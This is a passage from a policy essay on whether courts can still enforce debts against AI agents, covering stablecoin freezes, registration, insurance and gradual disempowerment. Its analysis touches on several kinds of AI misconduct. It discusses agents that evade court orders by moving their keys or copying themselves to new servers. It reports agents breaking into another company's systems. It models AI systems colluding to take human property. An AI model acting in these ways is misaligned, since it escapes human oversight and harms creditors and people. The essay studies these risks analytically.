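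The definition of a lawful order has a bigger gap for private creditors. It covers orders that a court or an authorised federal agency makes under federal law, whereas an unpaid invoice falls under state contract law. Federal courts hear contract disputes between people from different states, but only if more than $75,000 is at stake. The manufacturer's $40,000 judgment would therefore probably not trigger the duty, and neither would an English freezing order unless an American court gave it effect. A state court could still try to use its ordinary powers over third parties to make Circle freeze the tokens, though it is unclear how those powers apply when the holder isn't Circle's customer.

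The Act will thus help prosecutors and sanctions officials much more than unpaid suppliers. Those officials may matter more in determining how much power states have over agents, but most commercial disputes are between private parties.

### How much money do issuers freeze?

By April 2026 Tether had frozen more than $4.4 billion in total, including over $2.1 billion in cooperation with US authorities, yyctrader reports in *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*. It froze another $1.57 billion after a theft from the exchange Binance in October, which brings the total to about $6 billion, not counting any other freezes since April. Circle froze more than $800 million after the same theft, far more than it had frozen between 2023 and 2025. The analytics company AMLBot put Circle's freezes in that period at about $109 million and Tether's at $3.3 billion.

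Freezes are common enough to change how criminals behave, though they still affect few wallets. ForkLog cites an estimate by the analytics company Elliptic that issuers had blacklisted about 5,700 wallets by the end of 2025.

Criminals nevertheless use stablecoins more than any other kind of crypto. Chainalysis estimates that stablecoins made up 84% of illicit crypto transactions by value in 2025, up from 63% in 2024. Courts can't get all of this money frozen, because some issuers are beyond their reach. Transactions in A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the Russian rouble, totalled more than $93 billion in less than a year. Its issuer is a company in Kyrgyzstan under US sanctions, so an American judge's order would have little effect on it.

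### A freeze that worked and one that came too late

The largest test so far is the theft from Binance on or about 29 October 2026, when North Korean hackers took more than $6 billion. Tether and Circle blacklisted addresses within hours, and several smaller issuers joined them. Daodu reports that a council with emergency powers over Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, was even able to freeze about $19 million in ether.

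Later, on 12 November, the authorities announced that they had court authorisation to seize or restrain $1.2 billion, according to *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). The United States then sued on 23 November to forfeit $1.1 billion so that it could go back to Binance, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026). The Korea Daily's *Binance Hack* (2026) reports that the $1.1 billion was in USDC. By the time it sued, the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, somewhat less than half of what the hackers took.

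If Tether and Circle had waited for those court orders, they would probably have found much less to freeze. The FBI observed that the hackers spent the first days converting what they could, mainly into ether (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* (2026) gives an estimate of $2.4 billion for the bitcoin and ether that the issuers could not freeze.

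The earlier theft from Bybit, a Dubai exchange, went much worse for the victim. In February 2025 North Korean hackers took about $1.4 billion, nearly all of it in ether and similar tokens. Bybit asked other companies to block the money, but one exchange, eXch, refused. Two months later Bybit's chief executive said that less than 4% had been frozen and that almost 28% could no longer be traced. German police shut down eXch and seized €34 million of crypto from it at the end of April, which was too late to stop most of the laundering.

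The same country's hackers carried out both thefts, and investigators knew about each one almost immediately. The main difference was probably that much of Binance's money was in stablecoins with cooperative issuers. The better channels for sharing addresses that the industry built after Bybit may also have helped.

Neither case is much of a guide to how a manufacturer would fare in collecting a $40,000 invoice. Every large issuer was watching the hackers' wallets, but nobody watches a small shop's wallet when an invoice comes due. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* lists Tether's reasons for freezing an address: requests from law enforcement, sanctions, its own risk analysis and restrictions at exchanges. An ordinary commercial debt isn't on the list. A business whose agent anticipates a lawsuit could swap $100,000 of USDC for ether within minutes, before the manufacturer's lawyers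 had finished their application.

A business that swaps its stablecoins for ether takes on price risk. It pays its rent and suppliers in dollars, so if it holds $100,000 in ether and the price falls by 20%, it loses $20,000. An honest business has little reason to take this risk, so most agents will probably keep their working money in stablecoins. The exceptions will include the agents that most want to avoid paying court judgments.

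Agents may also speed up the race to move assets before issuers freeze them. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that the Binance laundering involved about 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions. Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents made the decisions, so ordinary automation was evidently enough. Issuers can automate freezes too, but acting faster will catch more innocent people. Daodu warns that someone who unknowingly accepts stolen tokens in a private trade can have their own wallet frozen.

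### When software has the only key

If the business holds its $100,000 in bitcoin, the court has to act through whoever has the key. If that is the owner, the judge can order her to hand over the bitcoin and, if she refuses, punish her for contempt of court. In England the maximum sentence for contempt is two years. An American judge can keep someone in jail until they comply.

Contempt is usually a strong threat because most people would rather pay $40,000 than spend even a month in jail, but some still refuse. H. Beatty Chadwick, a Pennsylvania lawyer, spent 14 years in jail because he would not produce about $2.5 million in his divorce case. A judge released him in 2009 after concluding that more jail time would not change his mind.

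The owner might reply that she can't comply, because only her agent has the key. American courts accept inability as a defence, but they are suspicious of people who caused it themselves. In FTC v Affordable Media (1999), a couple had put the profits of a fraudulent investment scheme into a trust in the Cook Islands. Its terms required the foreign trustee to refuse them the money if a court forced them to ask for it. A judge jailed them for contempt anyway, and the appeals court upheld the finding. An owner who builds an agent to ignore court orders is in a similar position.

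The trustee still refused to send the money back. Punishing the owner gives other owners a reason not to build such agents, but it can't make her hand over a key she doesn't have.

A court cannot hold an ownerless agent in contempt, because a contempt order has to be directed at a legal person. Software also has no body to jail, and the court could only collect a fine from the same wallet it already can't open. If the agent is placed inside a company, the court can hold the company in contempt, but unless some human has the power to make the company comply, the court is still limited to a fine it can't collect.

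Authorities may still be able to reach the key, because it has to be stored somewhere. In 2022 American investigators recovered about 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, from a hack of the exchange Bitfinex. They had a warrant for a suspect's online storage account and decrypted a file there that contained the keys. The authorities also got hold of keys that the head of a Cambodian business group, accused of running scams with forced labour, had kept himself. The Justice Department has custody of that bitcoin, which is the subject of its largest forfeiture case.

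An agent that runs on a rented server may keep its key on that server, where a warrant could reach it. Some processors have a sealed area that even the server's operator can't read, and a key kept there would be much harder to seize. The cases above were also criminal investigations into billions of dollars. A manufacturer with a civil claim can't search a data centre, and English civil search orders, the nearest equivalent to a warrant, are expensive and rare.

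The court could instead order the hosting company to switch off the server, if it can find the company. If the server has the only copy of the key, erasing the server would leave the $100,000 on the blockchain forever, and the manufacturer would get nothing. A careful judge would therefore order the host to suspend the agent and preserve its data. This would prevent further harm, and might lead the agent to pay if it can receive an offer and acts to keep itself running.

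### What the agent still has to buy

Bitcoin in a wallet is useful only if someone accepts it. An agent that wants dollars, stock or computing power usually has to deal with a company that a court or regulator can reach, or with someone who will later have to deal with such a company.

Exchanges are the most important of these. After the Binance theft, the FBI published the hackers' addresses and asked exchanges and other crypto companies to block transactions "with or derived from" them. Bitcoin that regulated exchanges refuse can still be spent, but whoever accepts it will want a discount because it is harder to resell.

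The discount gives some leverage even over a wallet that nobody can open. Suppose marking the wallet makes its contents worth a fraction d less, and paying the debt would remove the mark. An agent that cares only about money will pay if

d × (value of the wallet) > debt.

For a debt of $40,000, the discount has to exceed 40% if the wallet holds $100,000, but only 4% if it holds $1 million. This pressure therefore works best on agents whose debts are small relative to their holdings, and it fails against an agent that owes nearly everything it has. It also depends on exchanges acting on the mark. They do that for an FBI list of North Korean addresses, but a manufacturer can't expect them to do it for an unpaid invoice unless a court orders it.

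Elliptic's tracing after the Binance theft partly fits this picture. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that about $175 million had gone into some 2,300 bitcoin, and that neither these nor the hackers' main ether holdings had moved when Elliptic looked on 7 November. The hackers may have had trouble spending so much marked money, or they may have been waiting for attention to fade.

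If the agent spends its bitcoin on kitchen scales, officers can seize the scales, and the manufacturer no longer needs the key. An agent that sells only data has no stock to seize, but a court can order an identifiable customer to pay the creditor what the customer owes the agent. This achieves little if customers pay in advance.

Computing power is a more promising control point because every agent needs it. English courts already make orders against companies that have done nothing wrong. In Cartier v British Telecommunications (2018), internet providers had to block websites that sold counterfeit goods, and the Supreme Court held that the trademark owners should pay the providers' compliance costs. A judge could in principle make a similar order against a cloud company whose server runs an agent that ignores a judgment. However, the trademark owners had a specific legal basis for their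 order that a manufacturer the agent failed to pay would lack.

The effect of such an order depends on the agent's alternatives. If the agent uses a model that only one developer offers, that developer can close the agent's account and may recognise it when it tries to come back. If it runs a downloaded model, it can keep a copy of itself and its key elsewhere and rent another server the same day, perhaps for a few hundred dollars. The manufacturer would then have to find the new host and go back to court, which would cost thousands of dollars each time.

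## Which policies would preserve the leverage?

Chasing an agent from one rented server to the next is expensive partly because the agent could buy the scales without anyone having to know who it acted for. Most proposals for keeping courts useful would either identify agents before they trade or make sure there is money to collect afterwards.

### Making agents register

Registration records who is responsible for an agent. Hadfield proposes a public register and a law requiring anyone who deals with an agent to check that its registration is valid. Employers already face penalties if they don't check that a new worker may legally work, as do banks if they don't check that a business customer has registered with the state.

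Once counterparties have to check an agent's registration, a state can remove most of the agent's commercial value by revoking it. If officials did this to the kitchen-scale business over the unpaid $40,000, its other suppliers, its landlord and its card processor would all have to stop dealing with it, even if it offered to pay in advance. Revocation is a much stronger threat than refusing to hear an agent's lawsuits, because it also hurts an agent that never needs to sue.

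Counterparties would pay for the checks, but software could make them cheap. Mistakes would be a bigger problem, because an official who revokes the wrong registration could close an honest business in an afternoon. Its owner would need a quick appeal to a judge, which Delaware's draft doesn't offer. A cheat could also register again under a new name. In the exclusion model, a new identity had to cost more than $80,000 to deter the $40,000 default, and no registration fee will be that high. A revocation therefore has to apply to any new agent the same principal uses.

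Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a lighter design from a workshop that month with 25 people from universities, AI labs, industry and regulators. An agent registers with a third-party registry and receives a pseudonymous identifier, which works like a licence plate. A supplier sees the identifier but not the principal's name, which the registry can disclose through legal process if the agent causes harm. The registry also holds a profile covering the models the agent uses and what its principal has authorised. A counterparty can ignore identity, confirm that an identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile. The design needs no new law or government body.

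Optional checks should work well when the person checking bears the risk. If one in fifty unidentified buyers never pays, a manufacturer that gives an unidentified buyer $40,000 of credit expects to lose $800, so it will gladly pay a few dollars for a check. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by the law professors and philosopher who proposed the A-corp, also predicts that counterparties will want proof that an agent has authority and that its company is solvent.

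A seller of ten-cent data who gets paid in advance has no reason to check an agent's identifier, or to turn away an agent that cheated somebody else. Optional identifiers therefore do little to exclude anyone, though they help courts compel payment because they lead to a defendant. Hadfield similarly objects that private registries can manage relations among their own members but not with outsiders.

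In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) tries to make registering an agent attractive instead of compulsory. His basic tier gives the agent an identifier. The standard tier adds legal protections, with limited liability as an incentive. For the full tier, the agent's side must post a surety bond, which pays creditors if the agent's side doesn't, and adopt a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read. Werbach expects the resulting information to support an insurance market without government mandates.

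A $40,000 bond would let the manufacturer give credit without worrying about where the business keeps its crypto. Creditors could lose money under the middle tier, however, because it shields a wealthy principal who would otherwise owe the full debt. Werbach answers that courts could remove the shield in cases of abuse. Counterparties could also insist on the full tier, but a stranger whom the agent harms would have no chance to.

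### Closing the courts to unregistered agents

A state could instead leave counterparties alone and refuse to hear claims from the agent's side until it registers. This requires almost nothing from the state. Two existing rules show how much the results can vary.

California uses the harsh version against unlicensed building contractors. In *Hydrotech Systems, Ltd. v. Oasis Waterpark* (1991), a New York company had built an $850,000 wave pool in Palm Springs and said that its customers still owed more than $110,000. The Supreme Court of California threw out the claim because the company had no Californian licence. The court made no exception for out-of-state companies or one-off jobs, or for the company's allegation that the customers had never intended to pay.

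One judge, Allen Broussard, objected that the rule would encourage people to cheat unlicensed builders. The majority replied that the state can discipline a general contractor who knowingly hires an unlicensed builder, and that a sensible contractor wouldn't risk liability for bad work. That reply depends on a separate penalty for the customer. A supplier that takes an unregistered agent's deposit would face no such penalty unless legislators added one.

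The rule also bars a firm from suing for any of its pay on a job, even if it was unlicensed for only part of the work. In *MW Erectors, Inc. v. Niederhauser Ornamental and Metal Works Company, Inc*, the Supreme Court of California held that a steel firm could not sue for $955,553 because it had started work on a Disney hotel about 18 days before its licence arrived. That sum included payment for work it did after the licence came.

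The California Legislature's *AB 678* (2001) went further and let customers recover money they had already paid. On the facts of the wave pool case, the customers could now keep the $110,000 and reclaim roughly $740,000. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, even an owner who knew the contractor was unlicensed can recover everything. FindLaw's *White v. Cridlebaugh* (2009) reports that the contractor can't reduce the refund with claims of its own.

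Porter Simon's *Unlicensed Contractor May Not Sue to Recover* (2022) reports that firms that lose this way have usually made a technical mistake, such as a builder forming a corporation and forgetting to put the licence in its name. These cases show how harsh the rule is, but they don't show how many builders got a licence because of it.

The Model Business Corporation Act's rule for out-of-state companies is much milder. If a company sues before it has registered, the court can pause the case until the company registers. Its contracts stay valid, and isolated deals are exempt. Few companies lose a good claim under this rule, so many have little reason to register before a dispute.

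The harsh version is riskier for honest counterparties. If the business can't sue, the supplier gains by keeping the business's $30,000 deposit without delivering, unless doing so would cost the supplier more than $30,000 in future trade. An honest supplier then has to compete with rivals who can quote very low prices because they don't plan to deliver. If legislators made an unregistered agent's contracts void for both sides, instead of only barring the agent's side from suing, the manufacturer with the unpaid invoice would also lose its claim for the price.

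A sensible compromise is to let the agent's side register late, pay a penalty and then sue. Suppose registration costs $500 a year and a business has a 5% chance each year of needing a court. Waiting to register until a dispute arises saves money on average unless the penalty exceeds $10,000. With a penalty slightly above that, the supplier would still have to repay the full $30,000, but the state would keep about a third of it. This wouldn't help an ownerless agent, because nobody could register it, so the supplier would keep the agent's deposit. Officials could claim such deposits for a fund that pays unregistered agents' creditors, but they would first have to find out that the deposits exist.

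### Making sure there is money

Registration does little for the manufacturer if the registered principal has no money. Legislators could require each agent or its principal to hold capital or carry insurance.

Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, consider capital requirements for ownerless agents as an experiment rather than a recommendation. One difficulty is that an agent needs money before it can register, so it must borrow the money or earn it outside the system. Another is that capital requirements work like a tax. If American banks had to fund 80% of their business with capital, much lending would move to less regulated firms, and agents could move in the same way.

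For rare accidents, buying insurance costs an agent's owner much less than setting aside capital. Take an agent with a 0.1% chance per year of causing $500,000 of harm. If its owner has to set aside the full $500,000 and could otherwise earn 12% on it, the owner loses $60,000 a year. An insurer expects to pay out only $500 a year and might charge $700. But an agent that can drop its identity after a claim can also drop its record, as Cowen and Pearson point out, so its premium would no longer reflect its risk. The agent might also pay a person with no savings to open accounts in its place.

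Insurers may not be ready for a compulsory scheme. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most cover for agents today is "silent", meaning that it comes from existing cyber and liability policies whose prices don't reflect it. Insurers have started to exclude AI risks from these policies. Loss records also go out of date quickly, because the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

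The bigger problem is that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 agents like the one above, collecting $70 million a year in premiums and expecting $50 million in claims. If a defect in one model makes 1% of the agents cause their accidents at once, the insurer owes $500 million, more than seven years of premiums. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by model suppliers' failures. A compulsory policy with that exclusion would leave victims unpaid in the kind of disaster where they most need coverage.

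They think insurers could offer cover in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they share incident data, standards and risk models. Several of them work for insurers and would benefit from a larger market, but this makes their doubts about current cover more credible. Until then, legislators could require modest cover from agents that take credit or hold customers' money, and raise the amount as the market grows.

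Strict liability would make whoever deploys an agent pay for the harm it causes, even if they weren't at fault. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns that deployers will use agents less if they can't manage or insure this risk. Negligence is a milder standard, but developers might escape liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted exactly how the harm came about. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that courts shouldn't accept that defence merely because the path to the harm was new or obscure. Zucca proposes putting most unpaid losses on developers, which would address the shared defects that insurers want to exclude.

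All of these rules need someone to hold liable. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan tested five liability doctrines and found that each fails when nobody can identify a developer or deployer, according to her abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She proposes requirements based on the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars: registration, identification, verification, financial backing, tracing throughout an agent's life, and a way to suspend it. A useful addition would be to keep the last registered principal liable until someone else registers in their place, so that people couldn't escape their agent's debts by abandoning it.

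### Duties on the companies that agents depend on

A law won't by itself make an ownerless agent register, but the companies that sell it computing power or exchange its crypto can refuse to serve it. Cowen and Pearson would start with computing power. They quote Rajagopalan, who compares an unregistered agent to a ship that flies no flag. The law presumes such a ship to be unlawful, so every law-abiding provider may refuse to serve it.

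The GENIUS Act requires stablecoin issuers to obey orders to freeze tokens, but only orders made under federal law. Congress could help ordinary creditors by extending this duty to final state judgments and to foreign judgments that an American court has recognised. Issuers would have to process many small orders, but creditors could pay the issuers' costs, as trademark owners do when English internet providers block websites. An agent could still swap its stablecoins for bitcoin before a freeze, but the bitcoin would be harder to spend if exchanges had to check registration.

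Many people distrust this kind of enforcement because of Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department program, begun in 2013 and ended in 2017, that pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. Broughel argues in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* that the program's fault was its choice of targets, and that a rule is defensible if legislators pass it openly and aim it at conduct that nobody defends. That argument is fair for fraud but weaker for unregistered agents in general, since most of them may be doing nothing worse than failing to register.

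Broughel also suggests a small fee on each agent transaction to discourage large-scale automated abuse. A one-cent fee wouldn't matter on a $218 order, but most of the agent payments that Chainalysis counted were for less than ten cents. The fee would add more than 10% to the cost of these small purchases, which never needed a court.

Cowen and Pearson go further and suggest that anyone who deals with an unregistered agent might become liable for what it does. This could be very unfair to an honest shop that sells a $40 scale to a customer it believes is human. Legislators could limit the liability to people who knew they were dealing with an unregistered agent or skipped a legally required check.

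Agents can also avoid these companies by running on private hardware, using stolen credentials or renting from a small foreign provider. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 Anthropic study which found that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Cowen and Pearson admit that the checks would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. Broughel answers that banks' identity checks have the same weakness, and that a rule is worth having if it improves behaviour at the margin.

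Hadfield and colleagues would start by having developers train agents to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse to deal in crypto unless a human explicitly tells them to. Users would occasionally have to give an extra instruction. If the rule counted supervised stablecoins as regulated, it would steer agents towards money that issuers can freeze. The rule wouldn't stop an owner who wants to hide money from the manufacturer, because she can give the instruction herself, and people who download a model can train the refusal away. It would therefore mainly guard against agents moving money into crypto on their own initiative.

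### Agreement between states

A register in one country doesn't bind the others, and large-scale business could move to a country without one. States could agree to recognise each other's AI-run companies if each company has a named human representative, an address for legal papers and a minimum level of assets. They could also agree on when to recognise an arbitration award that software helped to make. Countries that earn fees by registering companies with few questions would bear most of the cost.

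Shipping shows what such an agreement should include. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and the country whose flag it flies. According to Legal Service India, a site for legal articles, negotiators in 1958 considered letting other states refuse to recognise the nationality of a ship without this link, but they didn't adopt the idea. In the Saiga case of 1999, an international tribunal held that a weak link doesn't entitle other states to challenge a ship's nationality, so owners can choose a lenient flag fairly safely.

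Opinio Juris' *Is the Captain a Code?* (2026) adds that a flag state controls a ship largely through its master, an identifiable human, and that remote and algorithmic control weakens the state's hold. A treaty on AI-run companies would need a right to refuse recognition and a human who remains accountable when software is in charge, both of which the shipping rules lack.

Port inspections have partly made up for weak enforcement by the countries where ships are registered. Since 1982, a group of European countries has inspected foreign ships in its ports and detained unsafe ones, whatever their flag. Banks, warehouses and large markets could play the same role for AI agents, so a few big economies could start without waiting for the rest. Those economies could also abuse this power to shut out foreign competitors, which is a good reason to write down the conditions for access and let a court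 review refusals.

A large market can regulate AI providers beyond its borders. The EU's AI Act covers providers anywhere in the world if people use their systems' outputs in the EU. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's drafters had more static systems in mind. The Act's strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which excludes many agents, and the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

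### When stricter rules backfire

Each of these rules makes lawful trade a little harder for agents. Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on payments may drive agents to less regulated finance, and Cowen and Pearson fear a parallel economy of unregistered agents.

In the exclusion model, with the same income and discount factor as before, the expected loss from misconduct is p × s × $190,000, where p is the chance of exclusion and s is the share of income that exclusion removes.

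Tighter checks raise p, but they also lower s, because they push trade into advance payment, crypto and laxer countries, and exclusion no longer threatens that income. As an invented example, let s = 0.8 − 0.7p.

| Chance of exclusion (p) | Income that exclusion removes (s) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | $25,080 |
| 40% | 52% | $39,520 |
| 57% | 40% | $43,429 |
| 80% | 24% | $36,480 |
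| 100% | 10% | $19,000 |

The threat is strongest when p is about 57%, and it deters the $40,000 default only when p is between about 41% and 73%. The threat would be weaker if the state made exclusion certain than if it caught a fifth of cheats.

This result depends on how easily trade moves. If s = 0.8 − 0.2p, perfect checks would leave s at 60% and raise the expected loss to $114,000. More generally, if s falls linearly with p, stricter checks keep raising the expected loss up to p = 100% as long as they drive away less than half of the income that exclusion could have removed.

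A buyer of ten-cent data can easily switch to unregistered sellers, but a business that needs a warehouse for five years can't, because replacing the landlord's trust with locked-up money could cost $600,000. Cowen and Pearson describe wealth outside the legal system as partly "trapped", since its holder can't safely use it to buy property or enforce contracts. Strict checks therefore make most sense for leases, credit, bank accounts and agents that hold customers' money, and light checks for small purchases that agents pay for in advance. The August workshop also recommended stricter identification for more consequential actions.

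The model leaves out two effects that favour caution. First, a business that moves its savings from a bank to bitcoin escapes both seizure and exclusion, so strict rules can weaken both powers. Second, each agent that joins an unregistered market makes it more useful to the next one, so s might fall slowly for years and then collapse.

### The case for leaving the law alone

Some experts doubt that agents need much new law. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers, concludes in *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) that existing legal frameworks can allocate responsibility and liability. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven argues for targeted refinements of tort law instead of an overhaul, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Desai and Riedl (2026) think ordinary software engineering already handles several of the worries.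 Hadfield and colleagues accept that existing liability, property and company law may be enough to ensure accountability without giving agents legal personhood.

Recent events partly support them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators traced the agents to OpenAI, and on 16 November California sued OpenAI over its safeguards. The state didn't need an agent register to bring the case, because the defendant was a large, solvent company with an address.

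Kolt replies that the usual tools of monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. That is a stronger argument for software limits and logs than for changing who pays. Agents whose principals can't be found or have no money are a better reason for new law. Such agents seem to be rare in business today, so the case for requiring every agent to be registered is weak for now. The case for cheap preparations is much stronger, because a register or an insurance market takes years to build. Optional identifiers, a wider duty on stablecoin issuers and continuing liability for people who abandon agents would cost honest businesses little, even if ownerless agents never become common.

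The proposals differ in which gap they would close.

| Proposal | Forum shopping | Self-executing code | Crypto assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration with compulsory checks | Strong for trade inside the country; weak outside it | Strong when the other side is a lawful business | Weak unless exchanges also check |
| Optional identifiers and voluntary tiers | Some help in finding a defendant abroad | Weak | A bond gives creditors money outside the wallet |
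| No claims by unregistered agents | Modest, because the agent's side still needs the court where its supplier has assets | May backfire by making code more attractive | None |
| Capital, insurance and liability for deployers | Good if the money or insurer is where the agent trades | Good, because victims can collect without reversing the code | Good up to the amount of cover |
| Duties on issuers, exchanges and hosts | Weak against foreign companies | Some, if a company can still change the code | Good for stablecoins; indirect for bitcoin in self-custody |
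| Models that refuse unauthorised crypto dealings | None | Some, for agents acting on their own initiative | Some, but none against an owner who gives permission |
| Agreement between states | Strong among members | Little | Good for issuers and exchanges in member countries |

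## Would the leverage last if AI systems did most of the trading?

Most of these policies work because agents still need people. The kitchen-scale business sells to human shoppers, and its landlord and bank answer to a state that people run. If it instead did nine-tenths of its trade with other AI systems, and they settled their disputes in a private tribunal they all trusted, exclusion from the courts would remove only a small share of its income. The threat of exclusion would then probably no longer deter the $40,000 default.

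A state's power to compel would last longer, because warehouses, power stations and data centres can't easily move when their owners stop trading with humans. But using that power still requires a court that will give the order and officers who will carry it out.

### Hanson's case for shared law

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is optimistic about this in *Prefer Law to Values*. He compares a future with very capable AI systems to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. A retiree has few skills to sell there, so whether the residents respect a newcomer's property matters far more than whether they share the retiree's values. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on a small share of a very rich economy if AI systems used the same law among themselves as with humans.

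Hanson doesn't explain in detail why AI systems would keep to that law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay that began in doubt about his claim, gives two reasons that don't require AI systems to care about people. It treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone others try to rob. First, a plotter who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority, measured by power, before anyone reports the plot. Second, success would set a precedent, so members of the winning side could become the next victims.

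A small model shows how much depends on the precedent. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth, AI systems own the rest, and taking the human share costs nothing. Each AI system's wealth would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − h). If the precedent adds a probability q that the system later loses everything, taking part pays only if

(1 − q)/(1 − h) > 1, or q < h.

If people own 30% of all wealth, the added risk has to exceed 30% to deter the theft, but it only has to exceed 1% if they own 1%. In this model, people are safer when they own little, unless q is close to zero.

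q could be close to zero if everyone expects the theft to stop with humans. The essay therefore argues against any obvious line where the law might stop applying, and calls separate laws for humans and AI systems especially dangerous. It favors a wide variety of AI systems, mixtures of human and machine, and plenty of trade between them.

This complicates proposals to register AI agents, because a register would also identify who isn't human. For now, being able to find a defendant seems more important than avoiding this distant risk. But the risk is a good reason to put agents under the same property and contract rules as everyone else, and to register them through companies and principals where possible.

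The argument also depends on there being many independent AI systems. The essay accepts that three agents with as much power as everyone else combined could organise a takeover more easily than millions could. A million copies of one model might behave more like one agent than a million independent ones, and three companies already supply the models behind most deployments.

### Losing property without a theft

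Hanson acknowledges the danger that newcomers to a democracy could vote to overturn the law under which existing residents prosper. AI systems can't vote, but Kolt points out that companies, which can't vote either, have often shaped law to serve their own interests.

People could lose their property even if the law still recognized their right to own it. Suppose a new rule gives the owner of disputed property ten minutes to answer a claim. The rule treats everyone alike, but an AI system can answer in seconds, while a person who is asleep loses the property. Kolt worries about rules of this kind, including rules that change faster than people can learn them and standards of care that no human could meet.

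Openly separate rules could also be easy to administer. A state that wanted to treat a minority differently used to need officials to sort people and apply the second set of rules, but software can do this by checking one field in a register. If sharing the law with humans became even slightly inconvenient, the difficulty of splitting it would no longer offer much protection.

Enforcement can change while the rules stay the same. Kolt expects AI systems in government to gain some discretion over which laws to enforce, and against whom. A human creditor might keep the full legal right to collect from a data-centre company, but that right is useless if the software that schedules enforcement officers always puts such judgments last. Kolt also fears that AI systems could detect and punish every small violation, which would make debts easier to collect but leave people little room to resist a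 bad law.

History gives Hanson's argument only modest support. The essay on uncaring AI suggests that hated minorities usually fare better under law than without it, but its author admits not having studied this closely. It also notes that people have often taken such minorities' property, by force or under the guise of justice.

### When a state no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the strongest case against relying on shared law. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without human work. If AI systems replace that work, the second reason disappears and voting becomes less effective. This can happen if companies and governments simply keep choosing the cheaper or more capable worker, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

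They compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI-run businesses would have less reason to educate its people or listen to them. If machines also replaced police and soldiers, it would no longer need humans who might refuse an order.

If AI systems did most of the trading, a court's threat to exclude agents would also weaken. Take a state with $100 billion of tax revenue. If AI-run businesses pay $3 billion of it, excluding the worst tenth of them costs the state about $0.3 billion. If they pay $70 billion, the same step costs $7 billion, which may be more than the state spends on its courts. Officials would then be reluctant to exclude any business, and the threat would deter businesses less because they would know this.

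Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking share of the economy. Courts might still enforce a human's claim against a supplier, but they could no longer steer what agents do. In the absolute case, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technical progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost power. Voters who saw their incomes fall might instead stop the process early. Norway is a rentier state that was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped to create them. But Norway still needs human judges and police, so it isn't a full test.

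### AI in the claimant's chair

The courts are already changing, as a growing share of plaintiffs file without lawyers. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million American federal civil filings, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards, reaching 22.30% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found a similar rise, mainly in types of case that rely on formulaic documents.

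AI probably caused much of this rise. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compared prisoners' petitions with other civil cases in the same 89 districts, since prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more in the other cases than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points more after allowing for an earlier trend. Neither this comparison nor Cohen-Sasson's proves that AI caused the rise. In Cohen-Sasson's data, self-representation in contract cases, which matter most for agents' trade, rose by only 3.28 points.

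"Flood" also overstates the rise in total filings, which was just 2.9%, although average quarterly filings by people without lawyers rose 54.7%. Most of the extra work comes from reading what these people file. State courts hear far more small contract disputes, but Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* notes in its full title that a flood there is hard to prove.

Easier access to court has not clearly led to more wins. Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints whose text showed signs of AI drafting and found that courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints cited more law but won no more often. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that people without lawyers still very rarely win. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* interprets Shah and Levy's data more hopefully,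 as a hint that AI may be helping people reach court on their own.

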